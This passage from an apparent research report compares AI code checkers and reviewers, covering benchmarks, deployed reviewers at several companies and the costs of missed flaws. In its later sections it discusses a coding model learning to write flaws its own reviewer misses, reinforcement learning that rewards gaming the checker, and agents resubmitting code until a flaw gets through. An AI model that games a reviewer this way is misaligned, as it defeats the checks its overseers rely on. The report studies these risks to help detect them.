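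Lu and colleagues read 400 answers and sorted the errors into 12 types in four groups: looking at the wrong part of the code, misunderstanding what the code does, faulty argument, and invention or padding. Misunderstandings and faulty arguments were the most common for every model. A typical faulty argument included the evidence for a vulnerability but left out an existing check that prevented it. Invented variables and function calls were less frequent, so most wrong explanations were about real code but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Developers have a harder time dismissing these explanations than invented ones.

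The explanations also depended on surface features. Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 artificial programs from the Juliet collection by, for example, renaming variables and adding dead code, but left the flawed lines unchanged. With the basic prompt, average F1 for naming the right cause fell from about 53% to 27%. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models hardly changed under similar rewrites, but they tested tuned models and scored only the verdicts, which can stay the same when the reasons change. Lu and colleagues tested models without special training and scored the causes.

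### Making each step cite its evidence

Lu and colleagues also trained a checker, DAGVul, to produce better explanations. Its critique is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of steps linked so that no step depends on itself, even indirectly. Some steps state facts taken straight from the code, and every later step has to cite the earlier ones it relies on. Each line of argument must end in either a confirmed vulnerability or a reason why the code is safe. For the path check, a critique of this kind might go:

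1. `BASE` is `/srv/data`, with no separator at the end.
2. The function accepts any resolved path for which `startswith(BASE)` is true.
3. `/srv/data-private/keys.txt` begins with the characters of `BASE` (from step 1).
4. The function therefore opens a file outside the folder (from steps 2 and 3), so it is vulnerable.

Lu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the true diagnosis when it wrote the training examples, and discarded drafts that copied the diagnosis too closely. They first trained the checker to imitate about 8,200 of these graphs, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing the graph and reaching the right conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 judged the conclusion against the true cause. RationaleRM also bases its reward on both the reasons and the verdict.

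The test used 114 functions, half of them vulnerable. A vulnerability counted as found only if the model correctly identified its cause. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with the basic prompt. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Vulnerabilities found, of 57 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, no training | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
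| Imitating ordinary reasoning | 49 | 46 | 64.5% |
| DAGVul | 33 | 3 | 71.0% |

DAGVul produced far fewer false alarms than the model that imitated ordinary reasoning, but it found 16 fewer vulnerabilities. This trade-off might suit a team that has stopped reading its checker's warnings better than one guarding a payment system. F1 fell to 59.7% without the reward for the right conclusion and to 64.7% without the reward for a complete graph, so correct reasons seem to have mattered more than tidy structure.

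With a prompt that named the weakness, a DAGVul model built on Llama scored 78.9%, compared with 76.1% for the best result from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each found 43 of the 57 vulnerabilities, but Claude scored lower because it raised four more false alarms. Without DAGVul's training, coding agents that could explore the rest of the project scored 78.5% (Claude Code) and 81.4% (OpenAI's Codex) with the basic prompt. That trial was exploratory, but it suggests that access to context may help at least as much as a structured critique. None of the DAGVul experiments included a checker that gives a verdict without reasons.

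### When the warning points to the wrong line

An example from Lu and colleagues shows how a correct verdict can leave a vulnerability in place. A C function copies a network address with `strncpy` and may read beyond the end of the source data. Later it builds a string with `sprintf`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable but attributed the vulnerability to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who relied on this explanation would fix `sprintf`, close the report and miss the real flaw. The description of `strncpy` would also make the developer less likely to check it.

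This can be worse than having no warning, because the team now has a record that someone dealt with the problem. Running the checker again may not help, because it could approve the new version on the grounds that `sprintf` is now safe, even though the repair didn't work. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers who started from an AI review mostly stayed on the lines it pointed to, which suggests that the risk is real.

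The verdict can still be useful as an alarm if the checker's verdicts are informative and someone has time to investigate each one. A smoke detector is useful even though it doesn't identify the cause of the smoke. Here the function really was vulnerable, and a careful developer who took the warning as a reason to read the whole function might have found the flaw.

A checker doesn't need to write a critique just to flag vulnerable code. In the tests by Huang and colleagues on unrelated code, models without reasoning had higher recall and a slightly lower false alarm rate than models with reasoning. Even the models without reasoning would be hard to use in practice. If one function in a hundred were vulnerable, about 3.3% of the functions they flagged would be vulnerable, compared with about 2.2% for the models with reasoning. Critiques are worth writing only if they tell the developer where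 to look, so a checker whose reasons are often wrong loses much of its advantage over a classifier.

Another problem arises when a checker gives the same warning for a flaw and its repair. A developer who adds the missing separator to the path check may then have to choose between changing correct code again and ignoring the checker. A concrete input is more useful here than either kind of verdict. If the critique names `../data-private/keys.txt`, the developer can try it before and after the repair. A checker that names the wrong cause will usually fail to supply an input that works, so testing the input can show that the explanation is wrong.

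### From known vulnerabilities to AI-written code

The real vulnerabilities in these studies come from open-source projects, mostly in C and C++, and the artificial ones come from collections such as Juliet. No study reports separate results for AI-written functions. The audit by Lu and colleagues includes many memory errors, with out-of-bounds reads and writes the two most frequent types, but such errors are rare in ordinary Python code. An AI-written web service is more likely to have a faulty path check or a missing permission check, so a checker trained mainly on older C code would face unfamiliar flaws. If the VulnLLM-R results carry over, reasoning helps most in such cases.

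AI models often write tidy, well-commented functions with conventional names, so a classifier that has learned to associate carelessness with vulnerability might label this code safe too often. The rewriting experiments give some reason to expect this, because changes to names and layout were enough to lower the scores of models without reasoning, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

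Some of these test scores may overstate how well checkers work on new code. Famous vulnerabilities and their fixes are often in a model's training data, but code that an AI agent has just written is not. Nie and colleagues suspected that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were drawing on training data when they made correct predictions about the web server Nginx that depended on details missing from their input. Known vulnerabilities are also limited to those that somebody noticed, and most of these tests put the flaw inside one function. The accidental bugs that Sonwane and colleagues collected from a coding agent usually involved several files.

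The paired test applies best when a checker has to decide whether an AI agent's claimed repair of a vulnerability works. The code before and after the repair is then similar in the same way as PrimeVul's pairs, and the small tuned models did badly on such pairs with or without reasoning. A direct test for AI-written code would collect vulnerable functions that agents had written, confirm each flaw with a working exploit, and pair each function with a correct repair. The exploit would also show whether the checker's critique had named the right cause.

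## What deployed code reviewers have shown

Deployed reviewers read AI-written code in real projects, and few benchmarks test reviewers on such code. The flaws in it aren't labeled beforehand, so companies mostly measure how developers respond to the comments. Most of the figures are self-reported, and none of the companies compares its reviewer with a classifier that only gives a score. The evidence therefore mainly shows whether developers find written critiques useful, and only indirectly whether critiques catch flaws that a score would miss.

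The fullest account of a deployed code reviewer is *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a post about the one OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. This reviewer can search the whole repository and run code before it comments on a proposed change. OpenAI had designed its earlier reviewer, CriticGPT, for simpler tasks, and it wasn't suitable for everyday use.

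### Reading more than the change

Most earlier reviewers received only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and perhaps some surrounding code. This is fast, but the diff often omits something the change depends on. For the path check, it might include the line with `startswith` but not the line that sets `BASE`. The reviewer would then have to guess whether `BASE` ends in a separator, and could miss the flaw or report one that isn't there. A reviewer with access to the repository can look up the value, and one that can also run code can test the check on a path in a neighbouring folder. Better access can therefore raise recall while reducing false alarms, whereas asking a reviewer to report more problems usually increases both recall and false alarms.

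OpenAI tested GPT-5 as a code reviewer on recent commits to popular open-source projects and had people rate the comments. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With repository access and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. The test added repository access and code execution together, so it doesn't show how much running the code contributed.

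The ratings were also uncertain. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

Other evidence favours giving reviewers wider access to the repository. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that positive feedback rose by 8.1% when the Copilot reviewer began exploring the repository, though GitHub changed other parts of the design too. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 28% of developers reported incorrect AI feedback caused by missing code or documentation from outside the pull request, and 32% blamed a lack of unwritten project knowledge, which repository access can't supply.

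### When a comment is worth showing

OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment in terms of the probability p that it is correct, the saving S if it is, the cost V of checking it, and the extra cost F of a false alarm:

expected value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

The developer pays V whether or not the comment is correct. Showing the comment is worthwhile when the expected value is above zero, which means p × (S + F) must be greater than V + F. Dividing by S + F gives the minimum precision:

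p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 20 minutes in lost time and trust, and a correct comment saves 120 minutes. Comments are then worth showing if more than 30/140, or about 21%, of them are correct.

The minimum depends heavily on the times assumed. Trębacz described rejecting a comment on her own code, then finding after an hour of investigation that it was right. If V is 60 minutes instead of 10, the minimum rises to 57%. If checking a comment takes more time than the fix would save, the minimum is above 100%, so even a comment that is certain to be correct isn't worth showing. OpenAI uses this argument against pointing out a typo in somebody's research notebook.

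Precision also depends on the proportion of code that is flawed. A checker with 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would reach 21% precision only if at least about one function in 23 were flawed.

The minimum applies to each comment, not to the average. A reviewer whose comments are right half the time on average may still show some that are right only 5% of the time. The calculation also leaves out the loss from flaws the reviewer doesn't notice.

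The formula helps explain why OpenAI accepts an over-sensitive checker in training but not in code review. In training, nobody has to read each finding, so V is close to zero. In the example, that alone lowers the minimum from 21% to 14%, and a false alarm in training probably does less harm than one that interrupts a developer. A training checker may also have extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended.

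Trębacz and colleagues warn that one checker used for both purposes could fail at both. A coding model might learn to satisfy the checker by writing overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. They report no experiments on this, but *SWE-RM* found that a checker suited to choosing the best attempt was not necessarily suited to training.

### What an accepted comment shows

OpenAI reports that its code reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

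The lower rate on AI-written code could mean that the reviewer is less accurate there, that people care less about changes they delegated to Codex, or that the work they delegate is less important. Roughly half the comments still led to a change, which is respectable for a tool that reads so much code.

Acceptance rates don't measure how many flaws a reviewer misses. Suppose two reviewers each check code with 100 flaws. One makes 20 comments and the other makes 120, and developers act on half of each reviewer's comments. If every accepted comment fixes a different flaw, the first reviewer has caught 10 flaws and the second has caught 60, but both have an acceptance rate of 50%.

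The largest independent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), found a higher rate. Of 53,086 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on open-source Python projects, it counted 37,512 (71%) as useful. "Useful" usually meant that a person had marked the discussion as resolved on GitHub, which doesn't require editing the code. Most unresolved comments had no reply, so the reasons for rejecting them are largely unknown. In the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, the most common reasons for rejection were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had chosen the design on purpose.

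A suggested code edit was the strongest predictor of a useful comment, and developers were less likely to act on long or complex comments. A checker may need to write a long critique to reach a good verdict, but a short version with a proposed fix may serve the developer better.

Even an edit doesn't prove that the flaw is gone. A developer could respond to a critique of the path check by refusing any name that contains `data-private`, which would leave `/srv/data-old` open. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) studied this with artificial revision histories covering 441 complaints about small Python programs. Treating a complaint as settled once the lines it referred to had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still present. Alenezi designed the histories to include partial repairs and flaws that came back, so the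 figure doesn't estimate how often this happens on GitHub.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. But an engineer who ignores a bad comment may never mark it, so the true share of incorrect findings could be much higher. It also reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but more comments are useful only if the extra ones identify real problems. The system uses several agents to look for bugs and then checks their findings. On average, a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

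### Less time to reason

OpenAI also tested how the Codex reviewer's reasoning budget affected its recall. The test set contained problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The Codex reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens Codex had used to write the code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

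When the researchers cut the reasoning budget, recall fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. This is the most relevant result for critique-first checkers because it suggests that flaws in AI-written code take more reasoning to find. It is consistent with *Aletheia*, where longer budgets helped checkers pick the correct program. But the AI-written and human-written code contained different problems, so those in the AI-written code may have been harder.

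The test set contained only problems that somebody had already found. If the earlier reviewer had approved the path check, the missing separator would not be in the set, and the newer reviewer's recall would be the same whether or not it found the flaw. High recall on this set therefore shows that the newer reviewer finds what its predecessor found, but it could still miss most of the flaws in the code.

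### Bugs that reached users

Bugs that got past review are better evidence on recall. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective test of the company's automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. The reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release. These bugs are useful test cases because they had real consequences and Anthropic's engineers had missed them.

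Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, did better in a similar test. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of the bugs behind the 1,000 most recent commits tagged as fixes, according to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*. Human reviewers score zero on this test because it includes only bugs they missed, so the result is weak support for the documentation's suggestion that Sashiko is above human level "in some sense". A fair comparison would also include the bugs that people caught and Sashiko would have missed.

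These results are hard to interpret without knowing how many false positives came with them. Anthropic gives no false positive rate with its result. Sashiko's documentation gives a rate within 20%, but that estimate is based only on limited manual reviews. The fixes in Sashiko's test were also public, so Gemini may have seen some of them in training.

### Changes that skip human review

Meta goes further than most companies by letting some changes into its codebase without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

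RADAR combines a risk score with a language model that reads the code. The Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. If the risk is low enough, the language model sorts the edits into safe categories, such as removing unused code, or risky ones, such as a possible security flaw. It can approve a change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. This is close to pairing a classifier with a generative checker, but Adams and colleagues don't report how well the score or the language model works alone.

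The low incident rate may mostly reflect which changes RADAR handles. A human-written change normally qualifies only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. For changes by AI agents, the cutoff is typically the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% for tasks with a good safety record. RADAR also excludes some sensitive code, and changes that follow fixed, pre-approved rules can skip the AI review.

Adams and colleagues illustrate how much this selection could matter. Suppose the risk score flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The other 90% would include the remaining 40%, so flagged changes would have 13.5 times the incident rate of unflagged ones before anybody reviewed either group. Selecting on predicted incidents may also be why RADAR's advantage is so much larger for incidents than for reverts.

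Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. Sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers would be a much better test. They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The reported 35% reduction in review time is at least plausible.

### Trusting a clean review

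Even when a reviewer only gives advice, people may check code less if they treat its silence as approval. Trębacz said some people at OpenAI were starting to rely on the Codex reviewer this way, but that over-reliance was not yet a prominent problem. The company tracks how often problems get through. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later need bug fixes, but give no figures.

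Simple arithmetic shows how over-reliance could cancel out the benefit. If a person catches a share h of flaws and the AI reviewer independently catches a share r, together they catch:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − h) × (1 − r)

A person who catches half the flaws and an AI reviewer that catches a third would together catch two-thirds, if what one catches is independent of what the other catches. If the person starts to skim and catches only a quarter, the combined figure drops to half, the same as the person used to catch alone. If the two tend to catch the same flaws, a smaller drop in the person's catch rate would cancel the benefit.

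Some evidence suggests that people are reading code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and 46% on the rest. The large drop in both groups suggests that AI authorship is not the only cause. Fewer comments could also reflect longer changes or cleaner code, and the figures don't isolate the effect of AI reviewers.

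Developers know that these tools miss things. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. But developers who know this can still skim a change that the AI reviewer has passed. No controlled experiment seems to have measured whether a clean AI review makes people miss more flaws. The closest is the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which developers who started from an AI review mostly stayed on the lines it flagged.

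### When one model writes and reviews the code

The Codex reviewer and the Codex code writer are the same model given different tasks, so the reviewer may approve mistakes that come from gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, a model that hasn't learned that `startswith` compares characters could write the flawed path check and then pass it in review. The model could also learn during training to write code whose flaws its reviewer tends to miss.

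OpenAI looks for signs of this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems that developers act on when the code is written by Codex and when it is written by humans. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But a flaw that the reviewer misses produces no comment, so it can't lower the acceptance rate. Missed flaws might lower the number of comments, but so would better code. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against either risk.

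*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model finds different errors. Reviewers checked 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. Of the errors that either review found, 52% appeared in both when Claude did the two reviews, compared with 37% to 46% when different models did them.

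This supports using a second model, but it doesn't settle whether a model reviewing its own code misses the same flaws it missed when writing it. A mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer. On the code alone, Claude did better than the outside models. The errors were also planted, so they weren't necessarily mistakes Claude would make. The results also call for caution because Song worked alone and had no raw output for Claude's reviews.

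A different model may share many of the same gaps. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the figure may not apply to code.

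Models can also prefer their own code, but this may have little to do with recognising it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models judging the same pairs chose Claude's about 64% of the time. The preference was no longer significant once the code's style was standardised. Standardising style before review might reduce this bias, but it wouldn't give the reviewer knowledge it lacks.

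In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, describes another approach, in which several narrowly focused agents review each change. Clinton claims that these agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but gives no data. If the agents all run on the same model, separate instructions can direct them to different problems but can't fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

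Anthropic also has people check a sample of the changes that its reviewers approve automatically. These checks could provide the missing evidence on recall. Suppose a reviewer finds 300 real flaws and passes 9,000 changes, and people check a random 300 of those changes and find a flaw in 6. That would imply about 180 missed flaws and a recall of 300/480, or about 63%. With only six flaws in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be from about 70 to 390, and the people checking would probably overlook some flaws too. Clinton doesn't report the results of Anthropic's checks.

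## What a missed flaw costs in security

The number of security flaws that get past a checker depends partly on how many the code contains. Several benchmarks estimate this by giving a coding model a task that is easy to do insecurely, then running two sets of tests on the result. One set checks whether the code works, and the other checks whether it can be attacked. Because the benchmarks test coding models rather than checkers, they show how many flaws a checker has to catch but not which kind of checker is best at catching them.

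### Code that works and code that is also safe

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark of this type, had models write 392 web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. In the published version, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks, and on average attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Those models are now old, and published tasks tend to end up in training data. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to generate new tasks, with their tests and attacks, for less than $4 each.

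Newer benchmarks use existing projects. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can fill in code removed from 318 places in C and C++ projects where a vulnerability had once been. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 186 feature requests for which human programmers had originally committed vulnerable code. Endor Labs, a security company, runs an extended version of that test on new agents, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports its September results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages into 450 tasks, ranging from one function to a large part of a project.

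The table gives percentages of all tasks, except for the last column, which is calculated from the previous two.

| Test | Model and agent software | Works | Works and is safe | Unsafe share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5 alone | 54.1 | 39.3 | 27 |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5 with OpenHands | 79.6 | 51.3 | 36 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-Agent | 57 | 11.8 | 79 |
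| Haynes | Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 73.7 | 32.4 | 56 |
| Haynes | Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code | 87.2 | 37.4 | 57 |
| Haynes | GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 82.1 | 34.1 | 58 |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 89.1 | 24.7 | 72 |
| Wu and colleagues, with a security reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 87.6 | 46.2 | 47 |

On these tasks, around half or more of the working code from 2026 agents is unsafe. The tasks all come from places where somebody has already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured the harder ones, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary code. The results also don't show that AI models write worse code than people, because the people who wrote the original code got these tasks wrong. On the other hand, the attacks test only for known flaws, so some of the code counted as safe may have other flaws.

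The best result in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* rose from 24% of tasks both working and safe at the end of May 2026 to 37.4% by September. Haynes calls the rise in the safe share of working code, from roughly 30% to 42%, a "step change". But Claude Opus 5 had a safe share of 43.9%, slightly above both newer models, so the latest gain came from getting more code to work. The agent software also matters, since Endor Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 19.6% with Claude Code and 29% with Cursor. The company sells a security product for coding agents, which is a reason for some caution, though it has revised its own scores after finding that agents had reproduced published fixes from memory.

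In Wu and colleagues' main test, which doesn't mention security, the six models produced safe, working code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, 24.3% at path and file tasks like the path check, and only 0.7% at tasks about exposing information. When they added a sentence asking for secure code, three of the four models they retested gained 15 to 21 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained about one. The reminder did little for flaws that depend on an unwritten policy, such as which data a response may reveal. It is free, though, so a team should probably use it before paying for any checker.

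An agent can test its code carefully and still leave it vulnerable. In one attempt, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java file that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks and fixed a bug they revealed, and the finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the code read the settings with a library's default loader, which lets the uploaded file choose which Java classes to create, and it failed all four security tests. Two other models used the library's safe loader.

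### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Benchmarks can't show how many flaws reach published software. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* describes the Vibe Security Radar, a project that tries to count them. The project starts from public vulnerability records, searches each project's history for the change that introduced the flaw, and looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. By 20 March 2026, it had confirmed 74 cases, 39 of them of high or critical severity. The count for 2025 was about 18. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March.

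The true number is almost certainly much higher. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the radar, told The Register that 74 was a lower bound (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*). He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. It appears to be largely AI-written, but most traces of AI tools are gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. The project's dashboard, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, shows that only 24% of the advisories it scanned came with a fix, and tracing a flaw to its origin is much harder without one. Flaws in a company's private code usually get no public record.

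Some attributions may also be wrong. A co-author tag shows that a tool contributed to a change, but the tool may not have written the faulty line. An AI model, GPT-5.4, verified the recent cases on the dashboard, which carries a warning that its results may contain errors. The rise in early 2026 could partly reflect more use of AI tools, or more tools that leave signatures. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, but Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures. The count therefore can't show whether AI-written code has more vulnerabilities per line than other code.

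Several of the cases are subtle flaws in the sense used here. One version of OpenClaw put a file key from a chat service directly into the path of a temporary file, so an attacker who controlled the key could write outside the temporary folder. In another case, OpenClaw had a list of users allowed to send it commands, but an empty list allowed everyone. Tests with ordinary keys and a filled-in list would have passed.

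The radar doesn't record whether anyone exploited these published vulnerabilities. Zhao says they lead to breaches, but Georgia Tech's article doesn't describe one. Wu and colleagues cite earlier reports of agent-written code that stored secret keys in plain text or had broken logins, some of which attackers exploited. The 2026 evidence is much better on how often AI tools introduce vulnerabilities than on the damage those vulnerabilities cause.

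### Flaws that agents copy

A flaw that gets past review can also lead coding agents to repeat it in later code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks at 20 places in real C and C++ projects, varying only whether similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known vulnerability 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. The average gap across five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points.

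In a separate test on web backends, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of working, safe code by an average of only 3.4 points compared with no neighbours. The agents didn't need those applications for the task, which probably explains the smaller effect. Telling agents to follow the existing style made copying worse. Warning them about bugs in existing code reduced copying in the C and C++ projects but didn't stop it.

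Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had written for the C and C++ tasks. The agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, which shows that they often write flaws they can recognise. A separate review step would catch many of these flaws, even with the same model. But the agents reviewed only vulnerable code, so the result doesn't include a false alarm rate, and they still missed about 30% of the flaws. If reviewers miss a flaw because they take it for the project's normal style, they will probably miss copies of it too.

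### Two checkers and 10,000 changes

Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes, and 100 of them contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The company has to choose between two checkers. All the rates here are invented.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 10% |
| Flaws caught | 60 | 80 |
| Flaws missed | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 495 | 990 |
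| All alarms | 555 | 1,070 |

Checker B catches 20 more flaws but raises 515 more alarms. If every alarm costs the same to handle, B is worth using when a missed flaw costs more than about 26 times (515/20) as much as handling an alarm. Haynes assumes an engineer takes half an hour to review a patch, at $100 an hour. At $50 per alarm, B's extra alarms cost $25,750, or about $1,290 for each additional flaw caught. That seems cheap for a flaw in a payment system and expensive for one in an internal tool that holds no sensitive data.

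The result depends heavily on how common flaws are. If a share π of changes is flawed, and B has higher recall by ΔR and a higher false alarm rate by ΔF, then:

break-even cost of a miss, in alarms = 1 + (ΔF / ΔR) × (1 − π) / π

This gives the same 26 when π = 1%, about 3 when π = 10%, and about 251 when π = 0.1%. A company could therefore sensibly use B for code that handles logins, files or untrusted input, where flaws are more common and more expensive, and A for everything else.

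When flaws are very common, even the better checker's approval gives little assurance that a patch is safe. Of the 156 working patches by Claude Fable 5.1 in Haynes's results, 89 were unsafe. Checker B would miss about 18 of those and approve about 60 of the 67 safe ones, so roughly 23% of the patches it approved would be unsafe. By contrast, only about 0.2% of the changes Checker B approved from the company's 10,000 would be flawed.

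The calculation assumes that people handle B's alarms as carefully as A's. But they might act on every real flaw that A reports and wrongly dismiss a quarter of those that B reports, because B raises almost twice as many alarms. They would then fix 60 flaws with either checker. A company that sets a minimum precision for showing comments should apply it to the additional alarms, because only 20 of B's extra 515, or about 4%, are real.

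It also assumes that the two kinds of alarm take equally long to handle. That may be wrong if A returns only a score and B writes critiques, because a critique that identifies the right line could save the developer from searching for it. If B's alarms took less than 52% as long on average, they would take less time in total than A's, and B would be the better choice even before counting the 20 extra flaws. There seems to be no study of how long developers take to handle a score compared with a critique, although this could matter as much as a difference in recall.

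A missed flaw does more harm when the flawed code is copied. If each missed flaw leads to one copy that the checker also misses, every miss counts twice, and the break-even point drops from 26 alarms to about 13.

### Resubmitting code until it passes

AI agents can easily rewrite rejected code and submit it again. Suppose 30% of an agent's candidates are flawed, and the checker misses 20% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. These rates are also invented. Out of 1,000 candidates, 60 flawed and 630 sound ones pass, so 60/690, or about 9%, of the accepted code is flawed.

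If the company abandons the other 310 tasks, it ships 60 flawed programs. If the agent instead keeps trying until every task has an accepted program, and new candidates are like the old ones, about 9% of accepted programs are still flawed, so the company ships about 87 flawed programs across all 1,000 tasks. Each retry may produce sound code, but it may also produce a flawed program that the checker accepts.

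More generally, let f be the share of flawed candidates, m the share of flawed candidates that pass and s the share of sound candidates that pass:

flawed share of accepted code = f × m / [f × m + (1 − f) × s]

On a hard task where 90% of candidates are flawed, the same checker would accept flawed code two-thirds of the time. For 252 of the 450 tasks set by Wu and colleagues, none of the six models wrote code that both worked and was safe. If an agent can't write a safe version, resubmitting can only end in failure or in a flaw getting through. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of passing, a flawed program would get through within five attempts about 67% of the time. In practice, a checker may reject a flaw every time if it recognises it, or accept it immediately if it doesn't, so retrying is most dangerous when the verdict changes from one version to the next. Limiting the number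 of attempts, followed by human review, would be a sensible precaution.

A critique may help here because it identifies what to repair, such as the missing separator in the path check. With only a score, the agent has to guess what to change. But if the critique identifies the wrong line, the agent could leave the real flaw in place, as a developer could.

Training an agent against the checker can make matters worse, because reinforcement learning rewards any code that passes, including code with flaws the checker misses. Suppose training lowers the share of flawed candidates from 30% to 20%, but most of the remaining flaws are ones the checker can't detect, so it now misses 60% of them instead of 20%. The flawed share of accepted code then rises from about 9% to about 14%. Someone who watched only the checker's verdicts would see the acceptance rate rise from 69% to 84% and could mistake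 that for progress.

*The Verification Horizon* reports that models have exploited automated judges in training, but it's less clear how often this happens with security flaws. Trębacz and colleagues say there is "no clean direct measurement" of whether OpenAI's coding model learns to game its own reviewer. One way to test for this is to keep a second checker or a set of working attacks out of training and see whether they expose flaws in more of the accepted code over time.

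### When attackers and defenders have the same tools

A missed flaw does harm only if someone finds and exploits it. If q is the chance of that happening before the owner fixes it, and L is the resulting loss, the expected cost of a miss is q × L. In the earlier example, B was worth using if a miss cost more than about $1,290. If the loss would be $100,000, B is worth using when q is above about 1.3%. If AI tools raise q from 1% to 5%, the expected cost rises from $1,000 to $5,000, and B becomes the better choice although neither checker has changed.

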